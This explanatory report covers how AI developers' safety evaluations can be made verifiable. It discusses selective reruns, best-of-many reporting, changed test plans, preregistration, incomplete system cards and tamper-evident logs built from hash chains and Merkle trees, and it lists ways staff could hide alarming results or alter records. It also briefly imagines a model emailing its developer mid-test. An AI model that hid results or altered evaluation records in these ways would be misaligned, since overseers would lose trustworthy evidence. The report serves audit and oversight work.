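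Other tests are designed to ignore harmless changes and detect only the substitution of a different model. *KBF* (2026) uses a method based on the limits of a model's knowledge, which detected all 155 substitutions and rejected none of 16 unchanged models. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses a test calibrated on a range of legitimate ways to serve the same model. The test passed the false-alarm check on all 26 honest services and could detect a provider that sent only 10% of requests to a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) extends the approach to agents by comparing which tools they choose.

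These tests protect customers from paying for one model and getting another, so they treat some changes as harmless that a safety team would not. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) counts raising a model's reasoning effort, which lets it think longer before answering, as an honest change, but the extra reasoning can improve the model's performance on a hacking test. The only direct way to check whether the tested and released versions are functionally equivalent for a given risk is to run the relevant safety evaluation on both.

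### Whether small late changes need new tests

Rerunning everything is expensive. Expert red-teaming takes a lot of people's time, and a developer that had to repeat it after every correction might put off useful safety fixes. Heidecke's defence of the o1 tests suggests a general argument for not repeating them:

1. A near-final version scored below the warning level.
2. The developer made only small changes afterwards.
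3. Small changes to a model have only small effects on its dangerous abilities and behaviour.
4. The score was far enough below the warning level that a small effect could not have taken it across.
5. The result therefore holds for the released model.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but a developer needs evidence for each premise. Whether a change is small depends on how one measures it. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code for 42 steps, their test detected the change more than half the time, even on Wikipedia text. The difference may have been harmless, but even brief training can have effects outside its subject.

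The claim that late changes have small effects is more plausible for abilities than for behaviour. A model is unlikely to learn virology from a few hundred steps of training on politeness. Its willingness to use what it already knows can change much faster, as it did between two of the GPT-6.2 Astra variants that SecureBio tested. That change made the model safer, but an equally late change could make another model less safe. Developers should therefore repeat tests of refusals, honesty and sycophancy on the final version. Most of these tests can be automated at little expense.

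The margin is the easiest premise to check. The fictional model's 40% is ten points below the warning level, which leaves some room for a late improvement. But the share of tasks it solved at least once was already above 50%, so by that measure there was no margin. On one of Anthropic's virology tasks, the reported score for Mythos 5.1 was 0.81 against a benchmark of 0.80, so a slight difference between snapshots could have reversed the result. A reversal would have mattered little, because Anthropic was already treating the model as able to help with known weapons.

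Scores from several checkpoints can show how much late training changes the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes testing multiple checkpoints during training and basing the final judgment on both the release candidate and the trend. If the last four checkpoints of the fictional model had scored 39%, 40%, 40% and 40%, a jump after another week of similar training would be surprising, but the trend would be a poor guide if that week involved a new kind of training.

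### Recording changes after the test

A reader can judge this argument only if the record identifies both versions and lists everything that changed between them. The fictional company could record the hashes of the tested checkpoint, 41800, and the released checkpoint, 42100, and add a table like this before the release meeting.

| Change after 4 February | Reason | What staff reran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
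| 300 more training steps | Fewer refusals of harmless requests | 50 network tasks, with refusals reduced as before; all refusal tests | Network score 41%, up from 40% on the same tasks; refusals of harmful requests unchanged |
| Weights compressed from 16 to 8 bits | Lower cost | The same 50 tasks | 39% |
| New system prompt | Shorter answers | Nothing | No new tools or permissions |

The company should also record who decided that these checks were enough, and why. A sceptical reader could then object to particular decisions. For example, the 50 tasks give only 250 attempts per version, so the rerun could easily miss a five-point rise. Nobody tested the new system prompt, although a prompt can change how readily a model refuses. The reader might still accept the release, because a five-point rise would leave the score below 50%, but ask the company to repeat the refusal tests with the new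 prompt.

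## Completeness: unreported runs, changed plans and selective reports

A report can mislead readers even if every statement in it is true and it identifies the tested and released models exactly. The developer may have left out some runs or changed the test plan without saying so.

### Repeating a run after a bad result

Suppose the fictional company also has one harder task, breaking into a simulated bank, which the model attempts 20 times. Under the plan, four or more successes raise an alarm. The model's true success rate is 10%, so it succeeds twice in an average run, but the number varies by chance. If the attempts are independent, the probability of exactly k successes is

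C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. The probabilities of zero, one, two and three successes are 0.122, 0.270, 0.285 and 0.190. They add up to 0.867, so a single run raises the alarm with probability 0.133.

Suppose the first run produces five successes. The staff think this was a fluke, run the test again and get one. They report that the model succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts, which is true of the second run but omits the first. If they repeat every alarming run and report only the repeat, they will report an alarm only when both runs raise one, which has a probability of 0.133 × 0.133, or 0.018. This practice hides 87% of the alarms without requiring a false statement in any report.

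The staff don't know the model's true success rate, so they can't justify the practice by saying that a model with a 10% rate doesn't worry them and that they have only removed false alarms. The same practice also hides alarms about more capable models.

| True success rate | Chance of an alarm in one run | Chance of a reported alarm if staff repeat alarming runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.3% | 1.8% |
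| 20% | 58.9% | 34.6% |
| 30% | 89.3% | 79.7% |

There are often good reasons to repeat a run. If the simulated bank was broken, for example, the first result may be worthless. But people look harder for faults after a result they dislike. If a team checks only its alarming runs, it will find faults only in those runs, and every repeat will be another chance for a lower score. Score corrections can be biased in the same way. If the reviewer who corrected nine scores in the network test had read only the successful attempts, she would have missed any failures that should have counted as successes.

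The company can avoid this by deciding before the run which faults justify a repeat, checking for them whatever the score, and reporting both runs. A reader would then see five successes in one run and one in the other, a total of 6 in 40 attempts (15%). The combined figure would still be slightly too low on average, because the staff collect extra attempts only after a high score. But the reader would know about the first run and could ask what was wrong with it.

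### A register of every run

A run register is a list with an entry for every run that anyone starts. The harness creates the entry, with the next number in sequence, before the model receives its first task. The entry remains if the run crashes or somebody stops it. For the bank task, the register might look like this:

| Run | Started | Purpose | Outcome | In the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 5 Feb, 09:10 | Trial | Stopped after 3 attempts, wrong prompt | No |
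| 59 | 5 Feb, 10:02 | Final | 5 of 20 | No |
| 60 | 5 Feb, 15:40 | Final | 1 of 20 | Yes |

An auditor who compares the report with this register will notice run 59. Staff must enter each run's purpose before it starts. Otherwise, they could relabel run 59 as a trial after seeing the score. If somebody deletes the entry, the numbers will jump from 58 to 60. Somebody who renumbers the entries or avoids the harness will be harder to catch, but the gateway that passes requests to the model will still have counted about 20 attempts' worth of calls that match no entry.

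The register doesn't settle whether the staff had a good reason for repeating the test, and few outsiders will see it. But a company that keeps a register can easily state in its public report how many final runs it made of each test and the score from each.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Staff can also get a favourable result by testing several versions of a model and reporting only one. The best-documented case in AI comes from the public leaderboard on which Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the organisers let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. In March 2025, shortly before the Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard. The researchers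 found no private versions from academic laboratories.

To measure what a company could gain by withdrawing low scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the organisers. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so this gap is unsurprising. A company that could withdraw the lower score would have gained 17 points from chance alone. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

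The gain grows with the number of versions. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above the true value on average. Real versions also differ in quality, which gives the company more to choose from. Singh and colleagues simulated this too, but their paper reports inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

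Singh and colleagues did not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Several of them disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies is still good evidence that withdrawing scores distorts a ranking, because differences in quality could not explain the gap. The researchers want the organisers to publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

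A leaderboard rewards high scores, but a developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous ability. Reporting only the lowest of several scores would understate a model's ability, just as reporting only the highest would overstate it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite the leaderboard case and say that similar concerns might arise in safety testing in future. They do not claim that any developer has reported safety test scores selectively.

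### Preregistration

The plan for the network-intrusion test specified only "50% success", so the analyst could choose among four figures, from 37.6% to 58.5%. All four came from the same run, so a register of runs would not have exposed the problem with the 40% figure.

Preregistration means fixing the test plan and the rules for interpreting the results in a dated document before anyone sees the results. Numerical thresholds are an important part of such a plan. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not always have them for every risk, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

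Several groups have recommended preregistering AI tests, and UK AISI has said that it does so, but few have explained how. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-phase protocol. The table shows how the protocol would have applied to the network-intrusion test if the staff had followed it from the start.

| Phase | What evaluators write down | In the fictional test |
|---|---|---|
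| 1. Goals and objectives | The purpose, what they are testing, what would count as success, and their resources and constraints | Can the model break into networks unaided? The answer will inform the release decision |
| 2. Design | The methods they considered and chose, and how they will analyse the data | 240 tasks, five attempts each. The score is the share of tasks solved at least once, leaving out tasks that never start |
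| 3. Project plan | Timetable, staff and expected outputs, then a copy of everything so far in a time-stamped repository | Filed on 20 January, warning level 50% |
| 4. Data collection | The pilot, any changes to the protocol, and checks on the full data | 40 tasks dropped after the pilot, with reasons |
| 5. Analysis | Unexpected patterns, the planned analysis, and tests of how robust the result is | 110 of 188 tasks, or 58.5% |
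| 6. Conclusions and review | Conclusions, lessons, next steps, and a final report explaining every departure from the plan | Above the warning level |

With this plan on file, the company would have had to report that the model crossed the warning level. The analyst could still have argued that 40% was the fairer figure, but she would have had to say that she changed the measure after seeing the data. The plan would also have listed all 240 tasks, because evaluators file it before the pilot. A reader could then check whether the 40 discarded tasks were broken or just easy for the model.

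The filed plan can be public or private. Carro and colleagues suggest sharing a sensitive plan with a review board or a trusted outside body. They note that public filing discourages people from "preregistering" a study they have already carried out. If outsiders can ask for changes, a team that has already collected its data may be unable to make them. With private filing, a company could also file several plans and later produce whichever one fits its results. The repository should therefore number the plans, as the register numbers the runs. A company can also publish a cryptographic commitment to a confidential plan, as a later section explains.

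In phase 5, the protocol has evaluators explore the data and adjust the analysis plan before they carry out the planned analysis. An analyst who has noticed 385 successes in 1,000 attempts could therefore adjust the plan in a way that favours 40%. Such a change is harmless only if she records what she had seen when she made it and also reports the result of the original analysis.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol takes more work than writing everything up at the end. They advise against using it for purely exploratory work, routine tests with settled methods, or tests on a very short timetable. The last exception could cover many tests, since developers often test new models in a hurry. The protocol has also hardly been tried in practice. Five of its six worked examples apply it to studies that had already taken place and the sixth is hypothetical, so they show how to use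 it but don't test whether it makes results more reliable.

### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has used preregistration for much longer. The law in the US and many other places requires researchers to register clinical trials and state in advance which outcomes they will measure. The primary outcome is the main measure they will use to judge the treatment, such as the number of deaths within a year. A researcher who is free to choose it after seeing the results can pick whichever measure makes the treatment look best.

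In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether researchers kept to their plans. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015 and compared each article with the plan filed before the trial began.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with at least one undeclared discrepancy | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | 74 of 97 (76%) |
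| Planned secondary outcomes correctly reported | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without saying they were new | 365, or 5.4 per trial |

These figures exclude openly declared changes of plan, because Goldacre and colleagues counted an outcome as correctly reported if the article said it had been switched. They also published their coding sheets so that anyone could challenge them, and learned of only two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. They did not judge the researchers' motives or whether the switches changed any trial's conclusion. In eight studies covered by an earlier review that they cite, switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

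All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare such changes. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Some editors defended the practice, including those at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, who suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect a study's main results.

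Preregistration let outsiders find out that researchers had switched outcomes, but it did not stop the switching. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours, and was possible only because the plans were available outside the research teams. A plan that stays on an AI company's own server can't help the public, though it can still help the company's release committee if a member compares it with the results.

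Goldacre and colleagues also departed from their own protocol, adding two outcomes at the end of the study. They disclosed the additions in the article and explained why they made them, so readers can give those two results less weight.

### Keeping room for exploration

Some evaluators object that preregistration prevents exploration. Safety testers look for behaviour that nobody has thought of, so they need to follow up odd results. If a model tries to email its developer during a network test, the staff should investigate right away, even if the plan doesn't cover it.

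Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators may depart from a preregistered plan or explore the data freely, as long as they explain what they did and make clear which parts they had planned. The plan serves as a point of comparison, so the objection applies only to organisations that treat every departure as misconduct.

How much preregistration matters also depends on the claim. A genuine transcript of the model breaking into a network proves that the model can do it, even if nobody planned the experiment or predicted the result. But a reassuring result, such as a score below the company's threshold, could be the most favourable of many. Preregistration is therefore most useful when the company wants to use a result as a reason to release the model.

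A deviation log is a dated list of changes to the plan. For the network test it could look like this:

| Date | Change | Reason | What the staff had seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Dropped 40 of 240 tasks | 31 had no solution, 9 were duplicates | Pilot scores |
| 4 February, 11:00 | Added the share of attempts that succeeded as a measure | Easier to compare with an earlier model | The total of 385 successes |
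| 4 February, 16:20 | Changed nine successes to failures | The model read the string from a leftover file | The total, and a selection of transcripts |

Readers can use the last column to judge how suspicious to be of each change. The staff made the 28 January change before the final run, but they already knew which tasks the model had solved in the pilot. The analyst already knew the new measure would come out near 40% when she added it, so the report should treat it as secondary to the planned measure, which gave 58.5%.

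If exploration turns up a finding the company wants to rely on, the staff can write a new plan and test the finding on fresh tasks. For example, they might notice that the model fails whenever a network uses a certain kind of firewall. This could be a real limit or a coincidence among 200 tasks. They could predict the model's score on 50 new networks with that firewall, file the prediction and then run the test.

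Changing a measure openly is often an improvement. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.5 Instant* explains that the company introduced a harder set of conversations for testing disallowed content because models were scoring close to the maximum on the earlier set. It also warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, since OpenAI built the new set from cases its models had handled badly. Without that explanation, a reader might have mistaken the lower scores for a decline in safety.

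### What published reports leave out

People outside a company rarely see its registers or plans, so they have to judge completeness from the public report. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists what such a report should include. The current version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks (sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method) for chemical and biological risks.

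| Group | Examples of what STREAM asks for |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which scores would indicate a dangerous ability, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Test design and grading | The number of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts and tools |
| Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, and the number of runs |
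| Comparison | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | What would prove the conclusion wrong, how long staff had to study the results, and any notable disagreements |

A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing otherwise. The score covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks. A developer that reported the number of runs honestly would have to mention the repeated bank task. But most criteria apply to one evaluation at a time, so a report could score well while omitting an embarrassing test. Carro and colleagues criticize system cards from late 2025, including the one for Claude Opus 4.5, for giving very little information on why the developers chose the tests they reported or whether they had run others.

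*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 can apply to one evaluation. Of those 23, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that at least one report fully met. No report met the remaining seven. None gave an example question or a full account of elicitation, and none named a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions.

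Individual evaluations scored lower than this combined total. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best-documented in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Two of the o3 tests met 11 of 20 and 8 of 22.

A missing detail can change how a result should be read. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, using a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, ran a harder version that required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had apparently hidden an improvement. OpenAI stated which version it used, and it did not ignore SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only later. But its report did not explain that the format might make the two models look equal.

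Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the virology test. Even so, it gives a very different impression from a chart showing one Gemini model slightly outscoring another.

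Reed and colleagues had all helped to write STREAM, and some of the scoring depended on judgment. They reduced this problem by having two people assess most evaluations separately and by inviting the companies to object. The three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers had not ignored it. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time, and the results are weak evidence about today's much longer cards. STREAM does not yet cover evaluations other than benchmarks, such as expert red-teaming. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks were about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

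### A survey of 100,000 results

For *Evaluation Cards*, a much broader study, Reuel and colleagues gathered 101,843 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, according to the abstract. They used software to check each result for basic information. Combining results for the same model, benchmark and measure left 50,461 cases, of which 96.5% lacked a basic setting.

The temperature was missing in 93.9% of cases and the maximum answer length in 95.6%. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits on the run were missing every time. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, results were available from both the developer and an outside evaluator. In these, developers reported an average of 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for outside evaluators.

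They also examined who had reported each result. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare the score with. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold ignores, and others to different settings, but so many settings are missing that a reader usually can't tell which.

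These figures cover public benchmark results in general, many of them from leaderboards, and don't measure how well developers document confidential safety tests. The database may also omit settings that appear in a long PDF. Similarly, the field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark, but this doesn't prove that nobody had made a plan. The developer was the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. This is encouraging, although outsiders can repeat only tests that are available to them.

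### Late reports and later edits

Some developers release a model before its safety report, or without one. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the documents of seven developers. It found no relevant model card for xAI's Grok 3, and the model's announcement reported no safety evaluations. DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on R1 did not cover safety evaluations either. Google had published a 17-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was holding back a detailed technical report until the model series became generally available. It regarded the version people were already using as a "preview".

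A developer may have tested a model even if it hasn't published a report. But customers then have to decide whether to use the model without seeing the results, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the tests finished before the release. Staff who write a report after the release also know how the release went. A late report should therefore state when staff ran each test, when they finished the text and when the company published it.

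Developers also edit reports after publication, often for good reasons. OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores in its GPT-6 Astra card within three weeks, and its GPT-6.2 card has a change log. If an edit is unmarked, though, readers may not know that the report has changed. Suppose the fictional company changes "200 tasks" to "188 tasks" in its card in June without marking the edit. The new number is more accurate, but a customer who read the card in February and complains about it in July will seem to have misread it. After the break-in at the hospital, a court may want to know what customers could read in the card at the time.

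A public version history solves this with little effort. The company keeps every edition at a permanent address and adds a list of changes, each with its date, the old and new text, and a reason. Registers of clinical trials already work similarly. When researchers had amended their entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, Goldacre and colleagues used the register's archive to find the last version before the trial started. Without the archive, they might have compared the published article with a plan that the researchers had rewritten to match it.

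Readers also need a way to report mistakes. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal from *Evaluation Cards*, reviews 68 papers on the reporting of AI tests and recommends that each report link to a form for challenging its claims and name the team that will respond. The developer would publish its criteria and deadlines for handling challenges, and correct the report or test again if a challenge proved right. Medical journals' handling of letters from Goldacre and colleagues suggests that deadlines are needed, because even the letters that *The Lancet* accepted took an average of 150 days to appear.

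### Omissions for security and other omissions

A complete internal record may contain material that nobody should publish, such as a model's correct instructions for growing a dangerous virus. STREAM allows developers to leave out such details without losing points if they say in the report that they have shared them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body. They can also print a test question with the dangerous parts blacked out, so that readers can still see how difficult the question is.

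With an omission of this kind, readers know what sort of information is missing, why, and who has seen it. But if a report doesn't mention how many times the developer ran a test, readers can't tell whether the developer left the number out because it was sensitive or embarrassing, or just forgot to include it.

Security concerns rarely explain why a report omits the details that matter most for completeness. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a company ran a test twice, set its threshold on 20 January or dropped 40 tasks after a pilot. The exceptions are mostly descriptions of particular weapons and of ways to get around safeguards still in use. A company may also want to keep elicitation techniques from competitors, in which case its report should say that the reason is commercial. Some laws also limit what a developer may withhold, as a later section explains.

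Outside bodies could vouch for completeness as well as for secret details. An institute could compare the run register with the system card and state: "The company showed us 14 final runs of its biological tests. The card reports the results of 12 and explains why it leaves out the other two." Readers would then know that someone had checked for unreported runs, without learning anything about the pathogens. The statement would be reliable only if the register were complete, so the institute would need some way to check that the company had not removed entries before showing it.

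## Detecting later changes: hashes, timestamps and public logs

The fictional company controls the storage that holds its run register. Before an outside institute inspects the register, staff could delete the entry for run 59, renumber the rest and replace any hash kept beside the file. Cryptography can't prevent this, but it can make the change detectable if someone outside the company holds a short value computed from the original records.

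### Commitments to a secret plan

On 20 January the company files its plan for the network test. It doesn't want to publish the 240 tasks, because future models might train on them. It can instead publish a commitment, a value that binds the company to the plan without revealing the contents. The simplest commitment is the plan's hash. The company publishes the hash in January. In March it shows the plan to an auditor, who checks that the plan's hash matches the published one. Nobody knows how to write a second plan with the same hash, so the analyst can't change the measure after seeing the results without the auditor noticing.

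However, outsiders can sometimes work out a short or predictable document from its hash. Suppose the company commits to its warning rule on a standard form, where the only unknowns are a whole-number threshold from 1% to 100% and one of four ways to calculate the score. An outsider can fill in the form in all 400 ways, hash each version and find the match in under a second. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes the same risk for easily guessed fields in AI audit records.

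The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the company hashes together with the document:

c = H(s, p)

Here p is the plan, s is the salt, H is the hash function and c is the commitment. With a secret salt of 256 random bits, an outsider would have to try about 10^77 salts for each of the 400 forms. The company reveals the salt along with the plan. Until then it must keep the salt safe, because nobody can check the commitment without it. The company should also number its commitments, as it should with any privately filed plan.

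### Hash chains

A run register keeps growing. A separate hash for each entry would not reveal that somebody had removed an entry together with its hash. In a hash chain, each new hash also covers the previous one:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is entry i, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) uses a string of zeros for h_0.

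Suppose the register has five entries, and entry 3 records that run 59 of the simulated bank break-in had 5 successes in 20 attempts. An employee changes the 5 to a 2, which is below the alarm level. An auditor then recomputes the chain from the start and compares each hash with the stored one.

| What the employee changes | Where the auditor finds a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Entry 3 | At h_3, which still matches the old entry |
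| Entry 3 and h_3 | At h_4, which still depends on the old h_3 |
| Entry 3, h_3 and h_4 | At h_5, which still depends on the old h_4 |
| Entry 3, h_3, h_4 and h_5 | Nowhere in the file |

Recomputing three hashes takes a tiny fraction of a second, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can make a false chain consistent. The auditor will catch the employee only if she has a copy of h_5 from before the change. The company could send her the latest hash every evening. Each hash is short, but it covers every entry so far and their order.

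She also needs to know how many entries there were. If staff cut off the last two of five entries, the first three still form a valid chain. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for records of decisions by AI systems, therefore has an independent witness sign a statement containing the chain's identity, latest hash and length, along with the time.

### Trusted timestamps

The auditor knows when she received h_5, but a court might want better evidence than the record in her mailbox. The company can get a signed statement of the time from a service called a timestamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure.

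1. The company computes the hash of its run log and sends it to the authority, usually with a large random number that it uses only once.
2. The authority adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
3. The company checks the signature, the hash and the random number, and then stores the signed token with the log.

The authority sees only a hash, so it learns nothing about the test. Its token shows that the log existed by the stated time, but not that the harness wrote it during the test. The network test ended at 01:47 on 4 February. A token from 01:50 leaves staff three minutes to alter the log, whereas a token from 11 February leaves them a week. Timestamps can also expose backfilled forms. If a reviewer's form is dated 29 January but its first token is from the morning of the release meeting, a reader has no independent evidence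 for the earlier date.

RFC 3161 depends on an honest authority, since a dishonest one could sign a false time. *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) had already proposed schemes intended to prevent false dates even if the timestamping service colludes with its customer. In one of them, the service links each certificate to the one before it, as in a hash chain, so a back-dated certificate would not match the sequence recorded in certificates that other customers already hold. Documents stay private under these schemes, and the service doesn't need to keep records.

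A timestamp doesn't rule out that staff wrote the log before the test. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explained that a record can only be shown to have been made after a given time if it includes something nobody could have predicted before then. For the network test, the auditor could send a random number at 09:00 on 3 February, and the harness could write it into the first entry of the chain. Every later hash depends on that entry. If the chain's timestamp token was from 01:50 the next morning, she would know that somebody or something produced the chain within those 17 hours. She could shorten that period by having the harness timestamp its latest hash every minute.

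### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient for checking a single record. To show that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the company has to supply everything that comes after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much cheaper. The company hashes each log, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. Here is the tree for eight run logs, where m6 is the hash of log 6 and m5-6 is the hash of m5 and m6 together:

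```
                     root
           ┌───────────┴───────────┐
        [m1-4]                   m5-8
     ┌─────┴─────┐           ┌─────┴─────┐
   m1-2        m3-4        m5-6       [m7-8]
  ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐
  m1    m2    m3    m4   [m5]   m6    m7    m8
```

Suppose the auditor has the root and wants to check log 6. The company gives her the log and the three hashes in brackets.

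1. She hashes log 6 to get m6.
2. She hashes m5 and m6 together to get m5-6.
3. She hashes m5-6 and m7-8 together to get m5-8.
4. She hashes m1-4 and m5-8 together, and compares the result with her root.

If anyone has changed a character of log 6, her result will differ from the root. She doesn't need to see the other seven logs, but she does receive the hash of log 5 and could use it to check guesses about that log's contents, so the company should salt each log. Implementations also put different markers in front of logs and pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a log.

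Doubling the number of logs adds only one hash to the proof. With SHA-256, each hash takes up 32 bytes.

| Logs in the tree | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |

### Consistency proofs and independent witnesses

The three hashes that the auditor received are an inclusion proof, which shows that a record belongs to the tree with a given root. She also needs a consistency proof, which shows that the company hasn't rewritten old records while adding new ones.

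Suppose the company adds four more logs. It builds a small tree from them with the root m9-12, and the new overall root is the hash of the old root and m9-12. The company sends the auditor m9-12. She hashes her saved copy of the old root with it and checks that the result is the new root. If the company had edited one of the first eight logs, it couldn't find a value that would make her calculation produce the new root. Trees of other sizes may need more hashes, but the number grows very slowly as logs are added.

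The company could still keep two trees, one with run 59 and one without it, and show the full tree to the institute and the shorter one to a customer's auditor. Both would receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because each tree is internally consistent. Engineers call this equivocation. The institute and the auditor would discover it if they compared roots, but they may not know of each other.

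Independent witnesses can make the comparison for readers. Each witness stores the last root it saw from the company and signs a new one only if the consistency proof shows that the new tree extends the old one. Readers accept only roots with enough signatures. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. Two conflicting trees would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

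Witnesses handle only hashes, so a rival developer or a foreign government's institute could serve as a witness without learning what the tests contain. Witnesses have to be separate organisations. Abak points out that different keys don't prove this, because one party can control several keys.

### Certificate Transparency and SCITT

Certificate Transparency is the best-known working system of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may give an impostor a certificate in the bank's name. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to logs built as Merkle trees. The log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, or proof that it has been added. Browsers can check this response, and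 auditors check the log itself. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the system now covers billions of certificates.

The success of Certificate Transparency shows that public logs can work on a very large scale, but safety testing is not fully comparable. A bank knows which certificates it requested, so it can search the logs for any others issued in its name. Nobody outside an AI company has a similar list of the test runs that should be logged.

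Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend the method to signed statements about almost any product. Their architecture, SCITT, is an internet standard (RFC 9943). They wrote it for software supply chains and list falsified test results among the threats. The fictional company could use it as follows.

1. It writes a statement about run 59, with the run's purpose, the hash of checkpoint 41800 and the hash of the run log, and signs it.
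2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature and applies its published rules for accepting statements.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, a signed proof of inclusion.
4. The company attaches the receipt to the statement. Anyone who trusts the service's key can then check the two together, even offline.

If a statement is too large or sensitive to send, the company can sign and register its hash instead. It can also register the same statement with several services, so that readers needn't trust any particular one. If the run log turns out to contain an error, the company registers a new statement about the same run, and the old one stays in the service's log. As with a timestamp, registration may come long after the event, and the statements may not appear in the order in which the company signed them.

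### Designs for AI records and their costs

Tools that record AI agents' actions don't necessarily include these protections. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reviewed the official documentation of eleven such tools in June 2026 and found none that cryptographically protected stored records against undetected changes. Several designs from 2026 try to add this protection. NovaFabric combines a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Merkle tree for each agent run. Zhang built PunkGo, a program that puts an agent's actions into a Merkle tree on the user's own computer. To test it, Zhang bypassed the program and edited the third of five stored events. The event no longer matched its hash in the tree, so its inclusion proof failed.

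| Design | What the designer measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Recording one agent action | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds; about 400 actions a second |
| Kao | Hashing and signing one artificial event | 0.028 milliseconds; about 35,000 events a second |
| Beshane | Signing a record without waiting for the disk | 0.14 milliseconds; about 27,000 records a second |
| Beshane | Signing a record after forcing it onto the disk | 16 milliseconds; about 242 records a second |
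| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | Receiving uploads from 314 machines | At most about 62 requests a second |

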